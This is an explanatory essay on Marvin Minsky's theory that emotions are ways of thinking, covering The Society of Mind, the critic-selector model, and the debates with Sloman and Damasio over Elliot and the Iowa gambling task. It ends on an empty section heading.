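# Marvin Minsky's The Emotion Machine: Emotions as Ways of Thinking, in People and in AI

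## From The Society of Mind to The Emotion Machine

*The Emotion Machine* (2006) is a book by Marvin Minsky, an American computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). Minsky argued that emotions such as anger, fear and love are ways to think, not a separate faculty that colours or disturbs thinking. He described them as patterns of mental activity that arise when a mind switches some of its parts on and others off. He meant the theory both to explain people and to guide the design of machines. Much of the theory goes back to *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which he tried to explain how a mind could arise from components that have no mind.

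Minsky (1927–2016) studied mathematics at Harvard and Princeton, and in 1951 he built SNARC, one of the first artificial neural networks. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958, co-founded its AI laboratory and won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 1969. In an interview, *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (1998), he described his goal as "making machines that can think—by understanding how people think". To serve this goal, a theory of mind had to break each ability into parts that an engineer could build. No part could already have the intelligence that the theory was meant to explain, because then, Minsky wrote in 1986, the explanation would be circular.

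### A society of agents

*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to work on a robot in the late 1960s, when Minsky, his MIT colleague Seymour Papert and their students connected a camera, a mechanical hand and a computer so that the machine could copy structures made of children's blocks. The job took hundreds of small programs. No single method worked well even for seeing, because the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone and also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. The usual view in AI at the time was different. Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be a single personality that explores its goals as a traveller explores a landscape. Minsky and Papert started a book about their alternative in the 1970s but gave it up because the ideas were not ready, and Minsky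 later finished the project alone.

*The Society of Mind* consists of 270 short essays, most of them a page long, with many cross-references and no linear argument. Its basic unit is the agent, which Minsky defined in the book's *Glossary and Bibliography* as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. An agency is a group of agents considered in terms of what they accomplish as a unit. For simplicity, Minsky assumed that an agent is either fully aroused or fully quiet at any moment, so a mental state is a list of which agents are aroused.

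His main example is a child who builds a tower of blocks. An agent that Minsky named Builder makes the tower by choosing a place to start, adding blocks and deciding when the tower is high enough. Builder cannot add a block by itself, so it activates another agent, Add. Add activates Find to locate a block, then Get to pick it up, and then Put to set it on top. These depend on simpler agents such as See, Grasp, Move and Release. Even in this short chain, Find must not choose a block that is holding up the tower, so something in the system has to represent what the blocks are for as well as where they are.

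Because children also like to knock towers down, Minsky added an agent called Wrecker in the essay *3.1 Conflict*. He supposed that a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks, had activated both Wrecker and Builder. At some point the tower is high enough for Wrecker but still too low for Builder. Neither agent has authority over the other, and the longer their conflict lasts, the more it weakens Play-with-Blocks, which becomes less able to suppress its rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play, the agent above all three, until Eat or Sleep takes control and the child leaves the blocks. Minsky named this the principle of noncompromise. In the definition reproduced in MIT's *Glossary of Terms*, an agent loses standing among its competitors for as long as its subordinates stay in conflict.

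This lets a mind change direction without a central decision-maker, but it is crude. A long conflict weakens Play-with-Blocks whatever the conflict is about, and control goes to whichever rival is strongest. A child might wander off to eat, for example, and leave the problem unsolved. Minsky's later theory addresses this by adding critics, which recognise the type of problem before the mind changes its approach.

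### Memory as the return of an earlier state

Minsky's theory of memory comes closer to his later account of emotion. In *8.1 K-Lines* he described a K-line, short for "knowledge-line", as a wirelike structure that attaches itself to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea. Activating the K-line later arouses those agents again and puts the person into a mental state much like the earlier one. Minsky borrowed an illustration from Kenneth Haase, a student at the laboratory, in which a person smears their hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle. Every tool they use gets a red mark, so next time they can take out all the red tools at the start. Other jobs get other colours, and one tool may end up with several. Minsky noted that a wrench that turned out not to fit would also be red, so a working K-line would need some policy for leaving out the failures.

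Another difficulty is that the old state returns to a mind that is already busy. In *8.2 Re-membering*, Minsky imagined a person who once solved problem P and now faces a similar problem, Q. The K-line for P arouses the old agents while the agents for Q are still active, and some of the old agents conflict with the current ones. The mind could give priority to the old agents, but this might wipe out the work it has already done on Q. It could instead give priority to the current agents, or suppress both sides under the principle of noncompromise. Ideally it would arouse only the old agents that help with Q, but Minsky thought this was too much to expect of any simple strategy.

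He applied the same mechanism to feelings. A novice can remember how it felt to be at a concert but little of the music, while a skilled musician can recall details of timbre and arrangement. In *8.3 Mental States and Dispositions*, Minsky explained this by supposing that a single large K-line can bring back a widespread pattern of activity all at once. Describing the pattern is harder, because the person has to compress it into words. A feeling that is easy to recall but hard to express therefore need not be mysterious. Minsky also estimated that such a state could spread from one agent to a million in three steps (100 × 100 × 100) if each agent arouses a hundred others and the groups do not overlap.

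*The Emotion Machine* calls this kind of spreading change a cascade. In both books, a small signal changes which parts of the mind are active, and the new set of active parts is the new mental state. But Minsky described a K-line as turning agents on, while the later book gives equal weight to turning parts of the mind off. In its account, anger removes caution as well as adding speed and strength.

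### Infant emotions as competing specialists

Minsky approached emotion through a design exercise. In *16.3 Mental Proto-Specialists* he asked the reader to design an artificial animal by listing its needs and having engineers meet each one separately. This produces separate "proto-specialists" for needs such as thirst, hunger and defence, each with its own sensors and means of acting. Building an animal exactly this way would be impractical, since it would need a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet. The specialists therefore have to share a body, which forces them to compete.

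Minsky manages the competition with cross-exclusion, in which each agent inhibits all the others so that only one can stay active. Cross-exclusion also helps with learning. A child who has learned to reach for a cup when thirsty should not reach for one whenever it is cold or lonely. In *16.6 Motivation*, Minsky suggested that each specialist keeps its own memories and forms new ones only while its goal is active, and cross-exclusion keeps those periods from overlapping.

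As evidence, Minsky cited the familiar observation that infants switch within moments from contentment to "hunger-rage", whereas older children change mood less abruptly and show more mixed expressions. *16.9 Infant Emotions* gives two explanations. One specialist may take control and shut down the rest, or many may stay active while only one controls the face and voice. Minsky thought the second arrangement more efficient, because the other specialists would be ready in an emergency. It would also help the parent, since a baby that expressed a mixture of needs would be hard to interpret. A mechanism that exaggerates small differences and shows only the most urgent need therefore improves the baby's chances. Sudden mood changes support the idea that specialists compete, but they do not show whether the losing specialists shut down or stay active, because a parent would see the same face either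 way.

As a person grows up, the specialists, which were at first separate, begin to use one another without understanding how the others work. Minsky called this exploitation. He wrote in the *Glossary and Bibliography* that by adulthood these networks have become indescribably complicated, though no more so than the networks that people call intellectual. Separating an adult's emotions from their intellect therefore means describing the same structures from two points of view.

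### Intelligence without emotions

*16.1 Emotion* has an example of exploitation. A person growing sleepy over a task stays awake by imagining a rival, Professor Challenger. In Minsky's terms, the agent Work has no direct connection to Anger, but it can arouse a fantasy about Challenger. The fantasy arouses Anger, and Anger suppresses Sleep. Minsky considered this no less rational than using a stick to reach a distant object.

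In his best-known sentence on the subject, from the same essay, Minsky asked "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions" rather than whether intelligent machines can have them. He reasoned that any goal that lasts long enough will conflict with others, so a long project needs some defence against competing interests, and that defence is likely to produce what people call emotional reactions. He added that machines able to alter their own abilities would probably need many checks and balances. He also noticed that "machinelike" has two opposite meanings, complete indifference and implacable devotion to a single cause. Both suggest stupidity, since a mind wanders if it has too little concern and can do only one thing if it is too committed.

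The argument gives a good reason to expect that an intelligent machine with several goals will need machinery for protecting some of them and interrupting others. Minsky did little in the essay to establish whether that machinery should be called "emotion". Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, complained that the sentence takes machine emotion for granted and that the surrounding essay offers hardly more support. Drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, he distinguished feelings, which are states of the gut, hormones, immune system and peripheral nerves, from emotions, which are the brain's impressions of those states. On this view, a machine without such a body would have no feelings and so no emotions. This is a serious objection to calling the machinery emotional, but it doesn't weaken the case that the machine needs it. A later MIT project page, *Society of Mind/The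 Emotion Machine*, claimed more modestly that *some* of what people call emotions are mechanisms for managing conflicts among goals.

A larger problem with the 1986 book, by Minsky's own standard, is that nobody had simulated its theories. He acknowledged this in the *Glossary and Bibliography* and said it was partly because older computers were too small and slow and partly because he had not specified the theories clearly enough. *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book in 1991, and Minsky answered them together in a 26-page response, *Society of Mind* (1991). Twelve years later, Singh could still find few attempts to implement much of the theory, which he attributed partly to the mechanical details being scattered through the essays. In the 1970s, Minsky had defended working at this general level, arguing that the field lacked good ideas about the overall organisation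 of a mind and that low-level detail would miss the point without them. This defence is reasonable for a first sketch, but it leaves the book with a way of looking at minds and a stock of mechanisms, and no demonstration that the mechanisms work together.

### What the 2006 book changed

Minsky was already discussing the next book in 1998. When it appeared, "resources" had replaced "agents". In *Falling in Love*, the book's first chapter as republished by the website Edge, Minsky (2007) admitted to using the word "in a hazy way" for all sorts of structures and processes, from perception and action to ways of thinking about bodies of knowledge. He declined to assign resources to places in the brain, because research was moving so fast that any conclusion might be out of date within weeks. The new word does not suggest a small person inside the head, and it lets Minsky discuss a whole mood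 without first listing its smallest parts. But it is less precise. An engineer can check whether Find, Get and Put would stack a block, but has much less to work with when given "the resources that usually make you act prudently".

Minsky also paid more attention to what switches mental resources on and off. In The Society of Mind (1986), control shifted through conflict, cross-exclusion and the return of old states. In The Emotion Machine (2006), he addressed the question directly and answered it with the critic-selector model, in which critics recognise a type of problem and selectors switch the mind to another way to think. He also asked why a mind should ever turn a resource off, and answered that a mind with every resource active would be in constant conflict, just as a body cannot walk and run at once.

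The third change concerns the word "emotion". Minsky had complained in 1986 that people used it for too many purposes. He now called it a suitcase word, a single name for many different processes whose relationships people do not understand. He listed dictionary definitions of emotion, such as "a state of mental agitation" and "a nonrational aspect of reasoning", and remarked that they would teach little to a reader who did not already know what emotions were. Attempts to classify emotion words had not helped either, since nobody can settle whether anguish is a feeling or a mood. He kept using words like "anger" and "love", but he stopped treating each as the name of a single thing that a theory must explain, and asked which processes it involves. He treated "consciousness" the same way. His counts of the mechanisms it covers were loose. In 1998 he guessed perhaps 40 or 50, and in 2006 he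 put the number at more than twenty.

Unpacking suitcase words makes a theory longer, and Minsky thought it should. Physicists had explained a huge range of events with a few laws. He argued that psychologists had suffered from "Physics Envy" ever since, and were looking for similarly simple laws of the mind that do not exist. A brain has hundreds of parts, each of which evolved for particular jobs under the influence of tens of thousands of genes, so each part works by somewhat different laws. Minsky therefore proposed to look for more complicated explanations of mental events that seem simple. For example, "You look at an object and see what it is" leaves out how the eyes move, how the brain divides a scene into objects and how it matches them with past experience. Splitting one large mystery into several smaller problems leaves researchers with more problems, but ones they can begin to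 work on.

Minsky knew that this would offend scientists trained never to assume more than they need. He replied that it is worse to assume too little and use a word to hide what is left unexplained. If a mechanic says your car won't start because it is angry with you, the explanation is short but useless, and you would do better to ask about the battery and the starter switch. Many people in AI were also drawn to short explanations. In his introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Patrick Winston, a former student of Minsky's, observed that a scientific education leads people to expect a compact account of intelligence, and that some researchers now hoped to get one from neural networks.

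Minsky's evolutionary argument is a good reason to expect a finished brain to have many dissimilar parts. It is a weaker reason to give up on simple principles altogether, because a simple process such as natural selection can produce complicated machinery. The argument also does not show that Minsky had found the right parts. A theory with hundreds of resources can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, and finding out which behaviours it rules out would require a version exact enough to run as a program.

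## The theoretical argument that emotions are ways to think

The critic-selector model is the closest Minsky comes to an exact theory in *The Emotion Machine*. In draft chapters he put online in 2005, he built the model up from simpler machines, adding a part whenever the previous version could not do something people can. His argument about emotion depends on the finished model.

### From reactions to critics

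Minsky began with the artificial animal from his earlier book, for which engineers build a separate device to meet each need. In the draft of the first chapter, he gave each device ways to recognise a situation, knowledge about how to react, and muscles or motors. The simplest form of this knowledge is a list of If–Do rules, such as "If the room is too hot, open a window." He credited the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen with showing how well such rules describe some of what animals do.

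Minsky (2005), in *Levels of Mental Activities*, the draft of the fifth chapter, pointed out that an animal with the rule "if you see food, eat it" would have to eat all the food it saw. The If must therefore include a goal, such as relieving hunger. A third part of the rule, Then, predicts the result of each action, so that the animal can compare actions before trying them. The animal can plan by chaining these predictions, but the number of possible chains grows exponentially, so choosing a good search method can save far more work than applying a poor one faster. With two options at each step, a 20-step plan has about a million possible paths. Searching from both ends towards the middle reduces this to about a thousand paths on each side, as long as the backward search branches no faster than the forward one.

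To change methods, a mind needs parts that act on its other parts. A selector does this by activating one set of resources and suppressing another. Minsky thought that each major emotional state results from such a selection.

Critics determine when this happens. The If part of a simple rule detects an event in the outside world, but a critic can also detect an obstacle inside the mind, such as a stalled plan. In *Thinking*, the draft of the seventh chapter, Minsky (2005) gave sample rules, such as reasoning by analogy if a problem seems familiar, describing it differently if it seems unfamiliar, dividing it into parts if it is too difficult, and asking someone for help if nothing works. In his running example, Joan has made little progress on a report. A critic detects this and prompts her to take a break, and she wanders through her house and straightens an untidy pile of books. Minsky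 supposed that she tidies the books instead of reading them because the critics active at that moment represent them as untidy objects, not as containers of knowledge.

When two critics give conflicting advice, the mind could follow the one with the highest priority, the strongest arousal or the most specific advice. Minsky expected such simple policies to fail in complicated situations, so he added higher-level critics that correct the choice among lower-level ones. If too many critics are aroused, the mind should describe the problem in more detail, and if too few are, it should describe the problem more abstractly. After a series of failures, it should switch to a different set of critics.

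Minsky also considered what happens when this control goes wrong. A mind whose active critics never change keeps returning to the same approach. If too many critics are active, a person finds flaws everywhere and finishes nothing. If all of them are off, every problem seems to have gone away, which is how Minsky explained mystical experiences. These cases extend the model beyond problem solving by connecting particular faults in the machinery with recognisable states of mind. The model is less exact about high-level critics. Minsky noted that they engage so many resources that nobody can distinguish them from ways to think, so an engineer would not know where the diagnosis stops and the new way to think starts.

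### What anger and infatuation switch

In a talk, Minsky (2008) described anger mostly as a loss of certain abilities, whereas people usually think of it as something that takes over from reason. An angry person has turned off long-range planning, the comparison of possible actions and most of what Minsky called their "social diplomacy systems". A few other resources turn on and speed up the response, but Minsky thought most of the speed comes from stopping the slower processes. Fear works in a similar way with a different set of resources.

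Minsky's example of infatuation is a man named Charles, who says that his sweetheart, Celia, is "unbelievably perfect" and that he can think of little else. Minsky translated each phrase into a report about Charles's own mind. "Indescribable" means that he cannot work out what attracts him, "flawless character" means that he has abandoned his critical faculties, and "there is nothing I would not do for her" means that he has given up most of his usual goals. In Minsky's model, a process has switched off the critics that normally find faults in other people. It has also activated resources that replace many of Charles's goals with ones that he thinks Celia wants him to have.

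Minsky found the same pattern in intellectual work. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who said in his Nobel lecture that he fell in love with a theory before he could see its faults, and that his enthusiasm then held him to it despite the difficulties. In the draft of the seventh chapter, Minsky suggested that a mathematician who leaves a problem to "incubate" must also switch off many of the usual critics, or the mind would reject too many ideas too early. These comparisons are good support for treating infatuation as a way to think, since turning off criticism can help in mathematics as well as in courtship. They also make it harder to say what is specifically emotional about Charles's infatuation.

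In the draft of the first chapter, an imagined critic objected that the theory was too radical, since Charles still remembers his name and is the same in most other ways. Minsky agreed that simple on-off switching was a caricature that fits an insect or a fish better than an adult. As people grow up, they learn to arouse and suppress resources to different degrees. He described a child who reacted to every frustration with a tantrum and fell backwards on his head. A few weeks later, when the child felt a tantrum coming on, he would run to a soft place and collapse there. Some of his resources for self-protection now stayed active during the rage. Minsky explained mixed feelings similarly, as when a threat arouses parts of both anger and fear.

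A single selector can set off a cascade, because the resources it arouses may include other selectors, which arouse or suppress further resources. Small obstacles cause small changes, which a person may notice only as a passing feeling. Someone who fails repeatedly may go from adjusting their tactics to doubting their choice of profession, and they or their friends may then recognise a change in emotional state. Minsky was sure that a fly's brain cannot support the complex cascades that people recognise as emotional, even though people are tempted to say that a fly is afraid when it escapes from a hand. His account therefore implies that fear requires more than switching to an escape response.

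### The six levels

Minsky arranged these processes in six levels, each built on the one below. He illustrated them with the example of Joan, who is crossing a street to deliver her report when a car approaches.

1. Instinctive reactions: she hears a sound and turns her head.
2. Learned reactions: she sees the car and responds to a danger that she had to learn about.
3. Deliberative thinking: she compares alternatives, such as crossing and retreating.
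4. Reflective thinking: she reconsiders how she made her hasty decision to run across.
5. Self-reflective thinking: she remembers her injured knee and judges that she was reckless.
6. Self-conscious reflection: she wonders what her friends would have thought of her, and whether she lives up to her own ideals.

Critics can work at any of these levels. Near the bottom, they produce anger, hunger, fear and thirst. An excerpt from the published book on the Barnes & Noble website groups these as inborn reactions. At the top, critics compare a person's behaviour and prospects with their self-image. Minsky matched the thought "I could lose my job if I fail at this" with anxiety, and "none of my goals seem valuable" with depression. The levels also let an adult use an emotion on purpose. For example, someone facing an adversary can consider attacking or retreating, decide that intimidation would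 work better, and make themselves angry.

An imagined psychologist in the draft complains that reflection is just deliberation about deliberation, and that self-reflection is just one kind of reflection. Minsky agreed that the boundaries were indistinct, and compared drawing them precisely to fixing the borders between the seven seas. He kept the levels because he knew the theory was incomplete and wanted room to extend it. By 2008 he had conceded more, answering "probably not" when readers asked whether the theory really needed to separate reflective from self-reflective thinking. Merging the two would leave five levels instead of six, which matters little to his account of emotion because some parts of the mind could still detect and correct what other parts are doing.

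### Why a versatile mind has to switch

Minsky argues that no single method solves every kind of problem, and that a mind's methods would interfere with each other if they all ran at once. A versatile mind must therefore switch among them, and emotional states are some of those switches.

The claim that no single method is enough has broad support. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Minsky said that any one way of thinking, however good, would get stuck on some kinds of problems, "and you'd have to switch". Minsky, Singh and Sloman (2004) reached the same view about AI in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*. Researchers had developed techniques that each did well on one class of problem and poorly on almost everything else, and the three were convinced that none would turn out to be best. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, accepted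 the need for many methods but had already rejected in print the claim that intelligence requires emotions.

An invented example shows how much a machine can gain by switching methods. Suppose that it receives route problems and word puzzles equally often. Its map method solves every route problem in 2 minutes and its dictionary method solves every word puzzle in 2 minutes, but neither method ever solves the other kind of problem. A critic detects failure after 5 minutes and switches to the other method, so a problem takes 5 + 2 = 7 minutes when the first choice is wrong.

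If the machine chooses its first method at random, it is right half the time and takes an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 minutes. If another critic diagnoses the problem at the start and is right 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5 minutes. A machine with only one method, or with no way to switch, leaves half the problems unsolved however long it works.

| What the machine does | Problems solved | Average time |
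|---|---|---|
| Uses one method and never switches | Half | 2 minutes for those it solves |
| Chooses blindly, switches after 5 minutes | All | 4.5 minutes |
| Diagnoses with 90% accuracy, switches after 5 minutes | All | 2.5 minutes |
| Runs both methods at half speed | All | 4 minutes |
| Runs both methods at full speed | All | 2 minutes |

How long the critic waits before switching methods also matters. If it switched after 1 minute and each method had to start again from the beginning, the machine would switch forever and solve nothing. In the draft of the seventh chapter, Minsky likewise wrote that a way to think is useless unless it persists long enough to make some progress.

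The last two rows show a weakness in the argument. If the two methods do not interfere with each other, running both at once beats every form of switching. Even if they share one processor and each runs at half speed, the machine averages 4 minutes, which is better than choosing blindly and waiting for the critic. The need to switch therefore depends on how badly the methods conflict. Minsky thought the conflict would usually be severe. He pictured the brain as about 400 different computers and said that turning them all on would cause an "enormous traffic jam". But he acknowledged that people never stop breathing, balancing or watching for certain dangers. He also noted that people can walk and talk at once because the two use different resources, while speaking and writing compete for the same ones. The argument is strongest for actions that need the same body, such as attacking and fleeing,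 and for hard problems that need the same memory and attention. A machine with plenty of spare hardware could run more of its methods at once, but it would still have to switch when they competed for something it could not duplicate.

### From switching to emotions

Even if a general AI needs to switch between ways of thinking, it does not follow that it needs emotions. The machine in the example detects failure and changes its method, so it has a critic and a selector, but few people would say that it becomes frustrated after 5 minutes. The switch is also large for this machine, because it replaces everything the machine was using to solve the problem. If emotional states are one kind of switching, a machine might manage with the other kinds.

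Minsky would need a way to distinguish emotional states from other ways to think, and he had trouble finding one. When an imagined student in the draft asked how to do it, Minsky replied that the distinction is hard to make clear, partly because people have many names for emotional states and hardly any for ways to think such as reformulating a problem. He then offered Aristotle's view, which he called ancient but still useful, that emotions are feelings that change people's judgments and come with pain or pleasure. This would separate Charles from the machine in the example, but pain and pleasure are not part of the switching mechanism, so anyone who relies on them has to explain them separately. Minsky also grouped hunger and thirst with anger and fear, which raises a similar problem. All four change which resources are active, but most people would call only anger and fear emotions.

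Sloman explained the connection between emotions and intelligence differently. In an interview with Edge, Minsky praised him as one of the few philosophers who had not got stuck on the apparent simplicity of feelings. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) proposed that emotions arise from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. For example, the real or imagined violation of one motive can disturb processes that other motives have started. They argued that researchers would need to study the architecture of the whole mind to understand emotions.

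Sloman (2001) developed this idea in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* by dividing the mind of an animal or machine into three layers that operate at the same time. The reactive layer responds immediately, the deliberative layer considers what would happen if it took some action, and the third layer monitors and partly controls the mind's own processes. Fast "alarm" mechanisms can interrupt all three. They detect patterns crudely and make mistakes, but they are useful when careful thought would take too long. Sloman assigned a family of emotions to each layer. Being startled requires only reactions and alarms. Apprehension and relief require thinking about what might happen. Infatuation and humiliation involve a partial loss of control over attention, so only a mind with some control over its attention can have them.

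Minsky and Sloman therefore disagreed about Charles. For Minsky, infatuation is a way to think, with its own goals and its own set of silenced critics. Sloman described it as a disturbance in the control of thinking. He held that intelligence requires the mechanisms that make such disturbances possible, and that the disturbances are a side effect. He compared this to an operating system that runs several programs at once. This ability is very useful, but it can lead to thrashing, a state in which the system spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited the system to one program at a time would end both the thrashing and the benefits of running several, but that would not show that a good operating system needs thrashing. Sloman used the comparison to argue against Damasio, who had concluded from patients with frontal-lobe damage that intelligence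 requires emotion. The damage might have disabled a mechanism that emotion and good decisions both depend on.

In their 1981 paper, Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that make emotional states possible. Many readers took this to mean that intelligent robots would need the emotions themselves, a misreading that Sloman (2004) corrected in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* He also posed a dilemma for anyone who says that intelligence requires emotions. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim is true but empty, since nobody doubts that a mind needs preferences to choose. If the word refers to states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, the claim is false, because such states can get in the way of sensible decisions.

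Sloman's objection defeats the simple inference that switching implies emotions. It is less decisive against Minsky's own theory, because thrashing does no useful work and the changes of state that Minsky calls emotions often do. Minsky could point to the worker who stays awake by imagining an irritating rival, or to his suggestion that a flash of impatience can cut through a hopelessly tangled problem. Sloman accepted that some emotions are useful, such as aggression in an animal defending its nest, but a state can be useful without a mind needing it. He argued that crude alarms have to override careful thought only because careful thought is slow and lacks information, so a faster and better-informed mind would need them less. He also noted that rules of thumb can redirect a search without producing any emotion.

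Minsky could also answer that the machine in the example is too simple to be a fair test. It has only two methods and a timer, and it has no other goals. A general AI would have many goals that last for months and compete for the same resources. To finish anything, it might have to suppress some goals for long periods, stop weighing alternatives when time runs short, and make large changes to its priorities when an obstacle persists. A machine that did all this would resemble a determined or angry person much more than the one in the example does. This is his best answer, and it makes the claim more modest. Such large, lasting changes are a plausible requirement for a general AI, but his argument does not show that no other design could manage its goals.

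Or Minsky could refuse to separate emotional thinking from purely rational thinking. He called it a myth that there is a "rational" way to think, since the merits of any option depend on the rest of a person's mental state, including which goals are active. If no way of thinking is free of emotion, it makes little sense to ask whether a machine could be intelligent without emotions. But this returns to the side of Sloman's dilemma on which the claim is empty. If every way to think counts as emotional, the machine in the example has emotions too, and the word no longer helps an engineer decide what to build. Minsky does better to keep the narrower claim that states such as anger and infatuation are large and lasting changes in which resources a mind uses. Whether a machine with the same pattern of changes would be angry, or would only think as an angry person does, depends on whether anger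 also requires a body or a feeling.

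## Evidence from people, and how reviewers judged it

Minsky ran no experiments for The Emotion Machine. His evidence about people consists of everyday episodes such as Joan's unfinished report, dialogues with invented critics, and cases borrowed from psychology and neurology. Readers can check the episodes against their own experience, and the episodes show how much a word like "anger" leaves out. But Minsky wrote them with his own theory in mind, so they give little reason to prefer his theory to another.

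The borrowed cases are more useful as evidence because other people recorded them for other purposes. In *From Pain to Suffering*, the draft of the third chapter, Minsky (2005) quoted Kay Redfield Jamison's account of manic-depressive illness, in which the speed and style of a person's thinking change with their mood. He suggested that healthy people do something similar on a small scale. When they face a new problem, they might turn off most of their critics to collect ideas, as in a brief mania, and then turn many back on to examine those ideas, as in a mild depression. Jamison's account supports the link between mood and ways of thinking, but it does not show that critics cause the change, and she wrote that the cause was not yet clear.

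### Elliot

The case most directly relevant to the theory is Elliot, a patient Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot lost parts of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He still seemed intelligent, but his friends and employers felt he was no longer himself. When asked to sort documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or trying to decide whether to sort them by name, subject, size, date or weight. He was also unusually calm. Damasio talked with him for many hours and saw no sadness, no impatience, and no frustration with the repetitive questions.

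Damasio suggested that Elliot's reduced emotion had contributed to his bad decisions. Minsky proposed the opposite in the draft of the seventh chapter and kept the proposal in the published book. He suggested that the damage may have been mainly to critics, or to their connections, that had once set off the cascades people recognise as emotional. Elliot would then have lost his emotions because he could no longer use those critics to choose among emotional states. This explains Elliot's behaviour with the documents well, since a person without a critic to detect that "this isn't getting you anywhere" might easily read one page all day. It is less clear why trouble with decisions should make someone patient with a tedious interviewer. To explain that, Minsky has to add that the lost critics included the ones that produce frustration. His account then comes close to Sloman's, in which the damage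 disabled something that emotions and good decisions both need.

Minsky did not say how anyone could test his reading against Damasio's, but the two readings lead to different predictions. Suppose an assistant sits beside Elliot, tells him whenever he is stuck and suggests another approach. If Elliot has lost only critics, this should improve many of his decisions. It might also bring back some emotion, if the prompts can set off the old cascades. If Damasio is right, the prompts would help Elliot get unstuck, but he would still choose badly because no option would feel better or worse than another.

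Researchers could also weaken the emotional signals of healthy people without affecting their ability to notice problems. On Damasio's reading, their choices should get worse, while on Minsky's they might not. Weakening only the signals from the body would not be enough, because Damasio allowed for an "as-if" loop in which the brain imitates a bodily state without waiting for the body.

### The Iowa gambling task

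Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a feeling that a person has learned to connect with the expected outcome of an option. An unpleasant marker discourages the person from choosing the option and a pleasant one encourages it, and either can work without the person being aware of it. His group at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and takes one card at a time from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty.

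| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gains $250 |

The game ends after 100 cards, though players do not know this. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues' best-known experiment, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), compared healthy players with patients who had damage to the prefrontal cortex. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, and stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew about it.

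Bechara, Damasio and colleagues later summarised their findings in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). Everyone's skin responded after a win or a loss. Healthy players' skin also began to respond in the five seconds before a risky choice, and they came to prefer the good decks before they could say which ones were good. The patients, who had damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, showed no skin response before risky choices and played badly. Several of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

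So a person can know which option is better and still not take it. Damasio's group concluded that the patients lacked an emotional signal that helps turn knowledge into action. But the experiment cannot show that the signal has this effect. The results also fit Minsky's reading, in which a critic both warns people off a deck and makes them sweat. Losing that critic would remove both the sweating and the good choices.

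The main challenge concerned what healthy players know. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", were too vague to draw out tentative beliefs. They ran the game with 40 students and gave half of them a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most of these students could identify one of the decks that had given them the best results so far. Those who chose well could nearly always report enough about the payoffs to justify their choice. Unconscious markers were therefore not needed to explain how healthy people play.

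This experiment included no patients and no skin measurements. In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues argued that their hypothesis requires an emotional signal but not ignorance of the odds. They pointed again to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. The reply is fair, but the hypothesis then depends heavily on the patients, whose behaviour has another possible explanation.

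Maia and McClelland (2005) pointed out that the $100 decks look better until the large penalties arrive. To do well, a player has to learn to give up a choice that has been paying off, which psychologists call reversal learning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had changed the order of the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy players. If the patients lacked the markers that guide uncertain choices, they should have done badly on this version too.

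Fellows and Farah's result fits Minsky's theory better than Damasio's. Something that detects when a good choice has stopped working is a simple critic, and a person without it would have trouble mainly when they needed to change their choice. Bechara and colleagues replied that the signal to stop is itself a somatic marker. They also noted that many of these patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player has to notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed and find the new one. This is a problem for Minsky too, because his critics and selectors are meant to notice that a method has failed and switch to another. The damage cannot have removed critics in general. Maia and McClelland answered that changing from one rule to another, such as from colour to shape, depends on a different part of the frontal lobes from reversing a preference. Minsky could accept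 this because he expected a mind to have many separate critics, but his theory gave no way to predict which ones Elliot would lose.

After a loss, the patients leave a bad deck, just as healthy players do, but they come back to it sooner and more often. They seem to notice the problem without staying changed by it for long, so detection may not be their main difficulty. In Minsky's theory, this would mean a fault in what keeps a new way to think active, and not necessarily a missing critic.

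Later work on healthy players has given the somatic marker hypothesis only modest support. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between skin responses before a choice and success at the game, which would account for about 5% of the differences in players' success. In eight studies that compared the decks, the responses differed little between bad and good decks (a correlation of 0.10), and the true difference may be even smaller, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) found that players learned after they gained knowledge of the decks, without any difference in their skin responses to guide them.

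Knowledge does not explain everything either. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the students took an average of 22 to 27 cards from deck B but only about 14 from deck A. The two decks lose the same amount, but deck B wins nine times out of ten. These frequent wins attracted the students to a deck that lost them money in the long run.

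### The body as signal and memory

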